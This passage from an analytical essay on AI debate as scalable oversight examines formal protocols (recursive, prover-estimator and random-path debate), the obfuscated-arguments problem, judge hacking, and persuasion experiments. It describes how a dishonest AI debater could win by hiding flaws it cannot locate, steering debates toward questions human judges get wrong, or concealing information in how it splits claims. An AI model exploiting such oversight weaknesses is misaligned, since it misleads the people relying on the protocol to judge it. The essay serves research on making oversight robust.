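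Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more favourable result for the sender. Under fairly general conditions, a sender with an unknown number of tests can do as well as one who commits to full disclosure. In their example, a buyer begins with a 50 percent belief that a product is good and buys if that belief reaches 75 percent. The seller can run only one test half the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on. The seller repeats the same test and shows one favourable result if there is one. With the test they construct, that result would raise the buyer's belief to 83 percent if the buyer knew that nothing was hidden. Because the seller may have hidden unfavourable results, the buyer's belief rises to only 75 percent, which is just enough to buy.

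The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver can draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure, while Dai and colleagues require conclusions to fit the evidence disclosed. Both also measure the sender's success rather than whether the receiver learns the truth. In the example, a quarter of the products the buyer accepts are bad. The buyer's discount is correct only because the buyer knows how likely each number of tests is, but a debate judge has no comparable figure for the number of arguments in the pool.

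An opponent can make up for some of this ignorance. A judge who would never guess that a trial existed can still learn of it if the other side knows about it and has the space to mention it.

### Finding the decisive argument and recognising it

An opponent has to find a missing point before it can raise it. Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one can't refute, so they propose debates between two copies of the same model. But if neither copy knows a fact, neither will supply it, and the judge can't tell whether such a fact exists. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They argue that this would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.

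Training could also weaken the opponent. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other. Practising against earlier versions of the model can prevent this, but is not guaranteed to.

Once the opponent has made the decisive point, the judge has to see that it is decisive. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The argument narrows until both sides accept three statements and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. The judge doesn't know what a "free functor" is, but might still see that the fourth statement follows, which means Alice is wrong. She can't then claim a different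 error, because she has already committed to where the first one is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they leave open whether people are good at checking inferences full of words they don't understand.

On more familiar subjects, the judge understands the words but may already have a view. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe and find fault with the rest, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's best reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Bob then supplies exactly what Alice left out without changing the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which would help if their errors differed but not if they all believed the same falsehood.

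## The view that rules can limit what selection does

An honest debater can lose because it runs out of turns or can't find the winning point. A third view holds that the rules of a debate can make up for this. The rules can decide who chooses which part of an argument the judge examines, and they can make a debater lose for relying on an argument that one hidden mistake would overturn. Most of the work on this view is mathematical and concerns recursive debate, in which a claim is split into sub-claims until a human can judge one directly.

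### One path through a tree of claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with software. Alice, an AI system, submits a large change to a program, and Bob reviews it. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. Bob then disputes only the step that calls a library, a package of ready-made code, and says that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. A person who has never read the program can settle the debate by looking up which version is running.

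The possible debates form a tree. If every claim splits into $q$ sub-claims and the splitting is repeated for $d$ levels, the bottom of the tree has $q^d$ statements simple enough for a human to judge. Ten sub-claims and six levels give a million statements, and the human sees one. An agreed rule determines how the answers at one level combine into an answer at the level above. The rule might require every sub-claim to be true, or only most of them.

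In the original version, Bob chooses the path. If Alice's claim is false, at least one of her answers about the sub-claims must be false, and the same holds at every level below. If Bob always picks a false answer, he will reach a false statement that the human can reject. If Alice's claim is true and she answers every sub-claim correctly, every path ends in a statement that the human will accept. Showing the judge one statement in a million then does no harm, provided that Bob can tell which of Alice's answers are false. The 2018 proof ensured this by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

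### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described how a liar can exploit this. In her example, as retold by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but not which one. Whichever he picks, she divides it into ten smaller intervals.

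This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it. If only one sub-claim at each level is false and Bob has to guess, he reaches the flaw with probability $1/q^d$, which is one in a million with $q = 10$ sub-claims and $d = 6$ levels. The human would almost always examine an interval that contains no factor, and would side with Alice.

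The difficulty also arises outside number theory. According to AISI's research agenda, dishonest debaters in early human trials at OpenAI could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed handling ambiguity with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy can't adjust its meaning to suit what came later. The method is hard to test with people because nobody can save a copy of a human debater.

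One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. In a 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument in a form that a human could check. For the software example, she would have to document how every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters don't have to write out the parts they agree on.

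### Estimating instead of finding

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim as before. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and which combinations of true and false he considers likely. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human settles the last one.

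In every round, Alice earns a reward when she predicts the direction of Bob's error, and the reward's size depends on the error's size. Bob's earlier estimate for a claim has to agree with what his new estimates for its parts imply, and Alice earns this reward if she foresees a mismatch. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers.

In the example of the ten intervals, Bob says that each interval has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, but that exactly one of them does contain one. These estimates are consistent with his belief that the number is certainly not prime. If Alice picks an interval at random and says that 90 percent is too low, and a human can then check that interval, she has a 90 percent chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw from Bob no longer benefits her if she can't find it herself.

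Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions, using not much more computation than she does. But their upper bound on the computation he needs grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims. Going from five per level to ten multiplies it by about 65,000, so in theory the method is practical only when each claim has a few parts.

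The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 sub-claims, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each has a 99 percent chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim, so Alice earns very little by correcting him. The protocol can't distinguish this case from one in which Alice is lying and Bob is honestly unsure where the lie is, so it rejects both arguments.

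An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if she has an argument that is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. Suppose the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, however the errors coincide. An early preprint's definition of stability left a mistake in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed.

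Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to require stability when humans make the final judgments, because a conclusion shouldn't depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical proofs for a computer to check, since these do depend on every step, and that debate could be kept for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

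### Checking at random

With Brown-Cohen, the same three researchers then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have Alice defend a research paper that an AI system wrote without supervision. It proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states her answer to the question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. Under the agreed rule, these answers must produce the conclusion she is defending, or she loses.
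3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate returns to step 2 for that sub-claim.
5. After $d$ rounds, a human judges the statement that remains. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer to it.

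Suppose Alice's paper relies on a statistical assumption that everyone would accept if most of the published papers in the field were correct and supported it. Each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Alice says this is true of two-thirds of the papers. If it is not true of a majority, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she claims, so checking one of those at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, she has no majority if even one is wrong, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

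The same arithmetic applies to the cases in between. A majority of 99 papers is at least 50, so a false claim of a majority must include enough wrong papers to bring the true count to 49 or fewer.

| Supporting papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if she is lying | Chance that one random check finds a wrong one | Sensitivity $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
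| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$, which Li and colleagues use to measure sensitivity. A liar must place enough errors among the sub-claims to reverse the conclusion, but can place them at random so that no particular sub-claim is likely to be wrong. The liar's best strategy keeps each sub-claim's probability of being wrong at or below $1/\rho$, and no strategy can set a lower limit for all of them. Bob can guarantee himself the same probability of finding an error by choosing well where to look. When every sub-claim must be true for the conclusion to hold, the liar needs only one error and can put it anywhere, so $\rho$ equals the number of sub-claims. Li and colleagues show that this measure is equivalent to stability.

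If the limit on $\rho$ is 4, Alice may proceed with 66 papers but loses at once with 55, whether or not she is telling the truth. She also loses if she divides the possible factors of a number into ten intervals, because that argument has a $\rho$ of 10. The obfuscated argument fails before anyone has to look for the factor, but the same argument would also fail if the number were prime. An honest Alice would need another way to support her claim.

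The path is also chosen at random in this version. In the original, it was chosen by an interested party who was supposed to know where the lie was. Here Bob contributes only his understanding of how the argument fits together, and he doesn't need to know whether any sub-claim is true.

### How often a random path finds the lie

At each level, a lying Alice has given at least one false answer, and Bob reaches one with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, he reaches a false statement at the bottom with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With 99 sub-claims per level, a limit of $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this lower bound is 1 in 64. The tree has $99^3 = 970,299$ statements at the bottom, so if it had a single flaw that nobody could locate, a random pick would find it with a probability of only 1 in 970,299.

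A 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie is still poor for a single debate. In the worst case a liar wins the other 63. The judge in the proof always gives the same answer to the same question, so the path alone decides which debate she loses, and the transcript share would be 1. But the rules guarantee a minimum chance that a random path exposes a lie, which makes it worthwhile to run the debate many times. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses in this model, so one loss proves that she is lying. About 190 debates would expose a liar with a probability of 95 percent.

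Repetition suits training, where a model goes through many debates anyway, better than it suits a person who wants one answer from one debate.

No rules of this kind can do much better for a given argument. Li and colleagues prove that if every step in a tree with $d$ levels has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, any method that is right at least 90 percent of the time must ask the human judge at least $0.8\rho^d$ questions. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three levels, that means at least 52 questions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole tree. The proof compares a case in which Alice is right with one in which a few of the human's answers are different, just enough to reverse the conclusion. If the method seldom asks the questions whose answers differ, it can seldom distinguish the two cases.

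The proof assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that a method can ask the judge questions and get answers but has no other access to how the judge decides. Some famous results in computer science avoid similar limits by examining the inner workings of the program that does the judging. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do this with a person, because that would require someone to "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether some weaker form of access would help.

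### How little of a transcript the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a transcript a judge needs to inspect. A problem's debate query complexity is the minimum number of bits, or single yes-or-no items, that the judge must read from the transcript or the original question. The debaters can write as much as they like without adding to this number.

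Their proof uses a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it, and the two earlier results that went into it, then checks whether her result follows from those two. For a calculation of about a million steps, it takes 20 bits to identify the step and 3 more to check it, so the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript of over a million, and would read 24 if the calculation were twice as long.

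The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently, meaning with debates of manageable length and a judge capable only of fast calculations. For all of these problems, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. Alice also simulates the judge by writing out the calculation the judge would have made after reading the debate, and Bob points to an error in it. Adding randomness to the judge's procedure doesn't reduce how much the judge needs to read for these problems.

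This result and the 52 questions that Li and colleagues require assume different debaters, so they don't necessarily conflict. The query-complexity account assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the mistake. Li and colleagues assume that nobody knows what the human would say about a statement until somebody asks. The 23 bits are enough when Bob knows where the mistake is, which he doesn't when an argument is obfuscated.

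The theorem also describes a case in which selection does no harm. Bob selects 23 bits out of a million, and the verdict depends entirely on his selection. The verdict is still correct, because a step in a calculation is either right or wrong no matter who reads it or what else they have read. The judge only has to check that step, not weigh Alice's best arguments against Bob's. Much of the worry about selection disappears if a dispute can be reduced to such a step, but it is harder to say how many disputes can be reduced this way.

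### Papers missing from the list

The majority example assumes Alice has listed all 99 papers in the field. Suppose there are really 300, and she has left out 201 that contradict her. Everything she says about her 66 supporting papers is true, so a random check will never catch her. Bob can't mention the missing papers either, because the rules let him object to the argument's sensitivity or pick a sub-claim, but not add a new one.

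Li and colleagues handle this through the agreed rule for combining answers. The rule must accept a split only if correct answers to the sub-claims guarantee the correct answer to the claim, and a human must be able to verify this easily. The rule is allowed to reject a valid split that is hard to verify. It should therefore reject a list with 201 papers missing before the debate on it begins. But somebody has to know that the list is incomplete, and a judge who has never studied the field might need an opponent to point that out.

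Alice could also claim that her list is complete, by saying that these are all the papers in the field and that most of them support the assumption. This adds one more sub-claim, which is decisive on its own, and raises $\rho$ only from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob would then check the completeness of the list about one time in five. The problem arises at the next level, where Alice has to show that no other paper exists. She would naturally go through the journals one at a time and say that none of them contains a paper she has missed. That argument has the same form as the claim that no interval contains a factor, and a single omission would defeat it.

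Prover-estimator debate has a related limitation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that it lacks the argument and counterargument of the original proposal. The estimator can express doubt about the prover's claims but cannot make its own arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention, as a problem for later work, that debaters might hide information in their choice of sub-claims.

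These rules, then, work best against false statements in an argument whose parts are all visible. They work less well against selection by omission, as in the example of the ten true facts. Even if Alice listed all ten and said truthfully that six favour X and four favour Y, a mistake in any one of the six would leave a tie, so $\rho$ is 6 and a limit of 4 would make her lose. The rule leaves close questions unsettled, which prevents a selected set of facts from settling them wrongly.

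### The judge as a fixed answer

All these proofs represent human judgment as an oracle, a device that always gives the same answer to the same question. That is a sensible simplification for studying how debaters behave, but it assumes that the judge's answer doesn't change with the arguments shown, which is the point in dispute. If the answer to each final question is fixed, selection can affect only which question the judge reaches. But a human judge who reaches that question has also read how each side described it, and might have answered it differently if the debate had taken another path there.

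The rules can provide some protection. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, Alice has to produce the evidence for the final question without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to what has happened. A judge could also see the final question without the transcript. But somebody still has to word the question, and a question about whether a study supports an assumption may make little sense without its context.

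Li and colleagues' protocol convicts Alice after a single loss, because a perfect judge never rejects a true statement. Even occasional mistakes by the judge make this rule unreliable. Suppose people wrongly reject 2 percent of the true statements they reach and wrongly accept 2 percent of the false ones. Over 190 debates, an honest Alice would lose at least once with a probability of about 98 percent, so a single loss would not show that she had lied. Counting losses could still separate an honest Alice, who would lose 2 percent of her debates, from a liar whose false statement turns up once in 64 debates, who would lose 3.5 percent. But telling those rates apart takes many more debates, and requires knowing that the honest rate is 2 percent and not 3.5.

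A majority vote of several judges would remove most random errors, but not the effect of a skilled debater who can present a true statement in a way that makes more people reject it. If the rejection rate rose from 2 to 3.5 percent, an honest debater would look exactly like the liar.

Researchers who work on debate say that their case depends on the quality of human input. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system won't take harmful actions on its own. In it, debate supplies the training signal. A post with the same title, which summarises the work, restricts it to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable. The system would do AI alignment research inside a company and would not be extremely superhuman. UK AISI's general research agenda lists human input among the gaps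 that mathematics will not fill, and assigns it to empirical research in fields such as cognitive science.

### Allowing for some wrong answers

In the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI calls systematic human error a weak point of the safety case and asks whether a protocol could tolerate it. Irving treats the judge's answers as partly random and assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

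Irving then lets Bob choose a set of questions and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than an $\epsilon$-fraction of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives the worst errors Bob can introduce. Such an argument will also survive the errors people really make, if these are no more common than $\epsilon$.

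A list of the questions Bob wants to alter would be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, named Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to his saved state each time, so he can't change his policy during the debate. The organisers can also ask him randomly drawn questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. The drawback is that Cliff needs a good strategy for the whole debate before it begins.

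The allowance may be too generous to Bob. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and $\epsilon$ is 1 percent, so he can alter 100 answers. To defeat Alice's claim about 66 papers out of 99, he needs to alter only 17 answers. If people's errors were spread evenly over the questions, they would on average affect less than one of her 66 papers, but Bob can use his whole allowance on this debate. One commenter on the post raised the same problem with questions about whether a computer program ever stops running. Questions about one particular program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob could alter every answer that matters to the dispute.

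Another commenter asked how anybody could measure $\epsilon$ for questions that have no reliable answer key. One suggestion in the replies was that more people with more expertise and time could sometimes provide one. Another was to raise $\epsilon$ until the debates stop helping with the work, then lower it a little. Its proposer conceded that this option "isn't amazing". $\epsilon$ would then measure how much caution the developer can accept, which could be well below the judge's real error rate.

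### Debaters who steer towards the errors

The more serious weakness, which Irving also points out, is that a fraction of questions has no meaning until someone specifies how often each question occurs. The mix of questions people ordinarily face could be very different from the mix that comes up at the ends of debates between trained debaters. If people are wrong about 1 percent of ordinary questions, and training leads debaters to end half of their debates on the ones people get wrong, the judge could be wrong in up to half of all debates even though the assumption still holds for ordinary questions.

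A debater can steer a debate toward questions people get wrong without understanding human psychology or planning a deception. Training makes winning lines of argument more common, and a line that ends at a question people get wrong will win when it should have lost. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses the path herself. Choosing the path at random, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, makes steering harder, but she still decides how to split the claim and therefore which questions the debate can end at.

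Developers can at least run trained debaters and collect the final questions their debates reach. They could then test people on those questions. It would still be an assumption that people are mostly right about them, and further training could lead the debates to different questions.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols: A call for solutions* (2026). Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues, who trained models through debate, expect it by default unless rules restrict the players. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win even in recursive debate, and juries with varied members might reduce the risk. They also credit the paper with the point that a judge has to be reliable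 on every claim an adversary can reach, not just accurate on average.

Carro and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't test this. Their debaters defended statements that the researchers had written in advance, so no debater could search for a claim that people tend to misjudge. Human accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent, averaged over questions that nobody had selected for being easy to get wrong.

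## How much arguments differ in force compared with the judge's prior belief

Selection can decide verdicts only if arguments for the same side differ so much in their effect that the difference can outweigh what the judge already believes. If all the arguments for an answer were equally convincing, it wouldn't matter which of them the judge read.

A simple model shows what to compare. Let $b$ be the judge's prior belief in answer X, written as log-odds, so that 0 means undecided and a negative number means a leaning towards Y. Let $a_i$ be the push from argument $i$, positive if it favours X and negative if it favours Y. The judge picks X when

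$$b + \sum_i a_i > 0$$

where the sum runs over the arguments in the transcript. A different transcript changes the verdict only if it moves this total across zero. A judge with $b$ close to zero may change sides after a small change in the arguments, while a judge with a large $b$ may give the same verdict on every transcript the debaters could produce. Researchers have measured both the force of arguments and the weight of prior belief, but seldom in the same experiment.

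### Two versions of the same message

The best evidence that persuasive messages differ little in their effect comes from experiments in which people read one of two versions of a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of such experiments, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis dealt with one choice a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or to use humour. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured the effect of each choice as the correlation, $r$, between the version people received and how far it persuaded them, and the median across the 30 choices was 0.10.

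Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that half of all readers end up agreeing with the message. An $r$ of 0.10 then means that about 54 percent of those who read the better version agree, against 46 percent of those who read the other. The last column of the table converts the remaining averages in the same way.

| Comparison | Average $r$ | Range expected in a new study | Gap in agreement at the average |
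|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided message | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 | 0 points |
| Statistics or a story as evidence | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 | 4 points |
| Median of all 30 choices | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.37 | 8 points |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 | 15 points |
| More or less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 | 18 points |

Most of the 30 choices concern the form of a message. The two closest to selection in a debate are the strength of the arguments and the amount of evidence, and both have about twice the typical effect. The expected range excluded zero only for more evidence and for a sales technique in which the speaker says something confusing and then restates the offer.

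A typical range is 0.54 wide, which implies that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than the median effect. Even the arguments that researchers classed as strong could persuade less than the weak ones in a new study. Some of this variation comes from differences in topic and audience, so it doesn't measure how much two arguments on the same question differ. But particular messages can differ a lot in their effects even when the average effect for that type of message is small.

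### Forty-nine advertisements

A better test of that possibility holds the method constant and changes only the message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, did this during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned each person in a sample of Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked the participants what they thought of the candidates. They tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people in all.

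The average advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between experiments. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* gives the largest positive estimate as 0.43 points on the five-point scale. With samples of one or two thousand, a few estimates will be far from the average by chance, and statistical tests could not rule out that every advertisement had the same effect.

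Coppock and colleagues conclude that the advertisements differed little in their effects. This is true in absolute terms, but the standard deviation of 2 points is large relative to the average effect. If that figure is accurate and the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 49 advertisements would move voting intentions by about 5 points, seven times the average. A campaign would get this larger effect only if it could tell in advance which advertisement was best.

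Campaign advertisements might also have small effects because voters have already heard the arguments, as persuasive arguments theory would predict. If so, a debate judge who knows nothing about the question should respond more than voters do. The experiments partly test this explanation, because some took place during the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates. The advertisements worked no better then, and possibly slightly worse, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

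### When number counts and when quality counts

Older laboratory experiments found clearer effects by changing the arguments themselves. Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974), in *The Relation of Cognitive and Memorial Processes to Persuasion in a Simulated Jury Trial*, varied the number of prosecution and defence arguments that mock jurors read. The more arguments one side had, the more the jurors' beliefs about the defendant's guilt shifted toward that side.

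In one experiment in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984), students read either three or nine arguments for a new examination, and the arguments were either all sound or all flawed. Some students believed that the examination could affect them, and others believed that it would not. The quality of the arguments made more difference to the first group, and the number of arguments made more difference to the second.

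These results imply that the effect of selection depends on how carefully the judge reads. Replacing a sound argument with a flawed one should matter to a careful judge, but an inattentive judge may treat the two alike and favor the side with more arguments. However, researchers in such experiments usually choose arguments from the extremes of the pool. Two arguments that a capable debater might use would probably differ less than one that readers find compelling and one designed to fail.

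### The force of a factual claim

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Most of the models tried to persuade participants to agree with a statement, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

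The researchers also varied the model's strategy. It moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could check was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true for this to hold, but being false gave them no extra force. One model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when it wasn't.

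The figure of 0.3 points per claim comes from a correlation across strategies, and a model that gives more facts may differ in other ways too. The correlation was 0.76, but with an uncertainty interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Still, the figure suggests why a single argument rarely changes a verdict. If claims had equal force, a debater would need about eight more of them to gain 2.4 points.

Another part of the study comes closer to measuring how individual arguments differ in force. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion. The chosen replies contained only about one more factual claim per conversation, which at 0.3 points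 per claim would explain less than a sixth of the gain. The rest must come from which claims the model made or how it made them.

With the most advanced models of the time, the same procedure added only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the scoring model has fewer differences to select on. The models also wrote all the candidate replies from the same instruction, and choosing among replies written with different strategies might have added more. Choosing arguments to suit the listener's known opinions and background added less than half a point on average.

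Combining model, instructions and training produced the largest effects. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A 26.5-point shift is enough to take somebody from a rating of 30 to the other side of the scale. Conversations in these conditions averaged 22 factual claims, compared with fewer than six across the whole study.

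### Equal word limits

A debater has no such advantage if both sides must be brief. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people arguing for the same positions on ten UK policy issues. Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

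Persuaders defending the same conclusion can differ in effect by a factor of almost three. Most of AI's advantage over the debaters came from writing more, an average of 294 words per reply compared with their 54. The researchers then gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching, which included seeing what AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised the number of factual claims they made by about half, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, which could have been chance. When the researchers instead limited AI to about 51 words per reply and delayed its answers to match human writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

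AI debates often have such limits, like the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Under equal limits, two skilled advocates may have about the same average effect even though they choose different material. Similar averages don't rule out larger differences between individual conversations, because those differences tend to cancel out over hundreds of conversations, but the transcript share depends on them.

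### What readers bring to an argument

These effects should be compared with the effect of prior belief. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, asked Americans how true they thought claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." were, then had them rate the quality of an argument about each claim. As Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, some arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, while others were circular or appealed to tradition, popularity or a famous person. Participants could tell good arguments from bad, but whether they already agreed with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did.

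One of the experiments used pairs of incoherent arguments made of essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, found a similar pattern among 840 UK adults who rated arguments about immigration.

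Related experiments by the same group found a lower ratio. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), belief could shift a rating by up to 1.95 points on a six-point scale, while the largest difference between types of argument was 1.45 points. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), the corresponding figures were 1.2 and 0.68. Belief therefore affected ratings between 1.3 and 3 times as much as argument quality did, depending partly on how bad the bad arguments were.

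All these ratios compare people who think a claim extremely false with people who think it extremely true. Most judges will be closer together than that. In the 2024 experiment, one step on the seven-step belief scale corresponded to a difference of about 0.33 points in rated quality. Replacing an appeal to authority with a good argument raised the rating as much as moving the reader four and a half steps, and replacing an inconsistent argument with a good one raised it as much as moving the reader about two and a half. For readers who lean only slightly one way, the quality of the argument mattered more than their belief did.

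Both experiments found that good arguments had about the same advantage over bad ones among people who disagreed with the conclusion as among those who agreed. This fits a model in which the effects of belief and argument add together, as in the formula above. It is also more encouraging for debate than if opponents had ignored good arguments altogether.

Rating an argument is also different from changing one's mind, since a reader may call an argument weak and still move a little towards its conclusion. Letting prior belief affect the rating can be reasonable. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a Bayesian model by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford in which prior belief should affect how convincing an argument seems. Someone with good reasons to think a claim is false has some reason to suspect an argument for it, even before finding the flaw. In an AI debate, however, the judge's reasons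 may be poor, and the judge will be just as suspicious of a correct but surprising answer.

### Jurors and the strength of evidence

Jury trials offer a different comparison, because they are also contests between two sides that end in a verdict. The review *Jury Decision Making* (Devine et al., 2001) found that the strength of the evidence was among the most consistent predictors of verdicts, while jurors' demographic characteristics seldom predicted them well. For *Juror Decision Making*, Visher (1987) interviewed people who had served as jurors in sexual assault trials and found that evidence explained more of their judgments than their own characteristics and attitudes did.

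Jury studies and the experiments on political arguments seem to disagree because they compare different things. Age, sex and education are poor measures of a juror's prior belief, since they are only weakly related to what the juror thinks of a particular defendant. Few jurors begin a trial with an opinion about the case as firm as most Americans' opinion about abortion. The strength of evidence also varies between cases mostly because the facts differ. A strong case remains fairly strong whichever three witnesses the prosecution calls, so the effect of the evidence's strength on verdicts doesn't show how much the choice of witnesses matters.

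Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) suggests how the two findings might fit together. They argued that jurors follow the evidence when it is clear but feel free to follow their own sentiments when it is close. In the formula, $b$ decides the verdict only when the sum of the arguments is small. A debate with word limits can make a clear case look close, as with the two advocates who showed three facts each, and the judge's prior belief would then decide the verdict.

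### How a few points can change many verdicts

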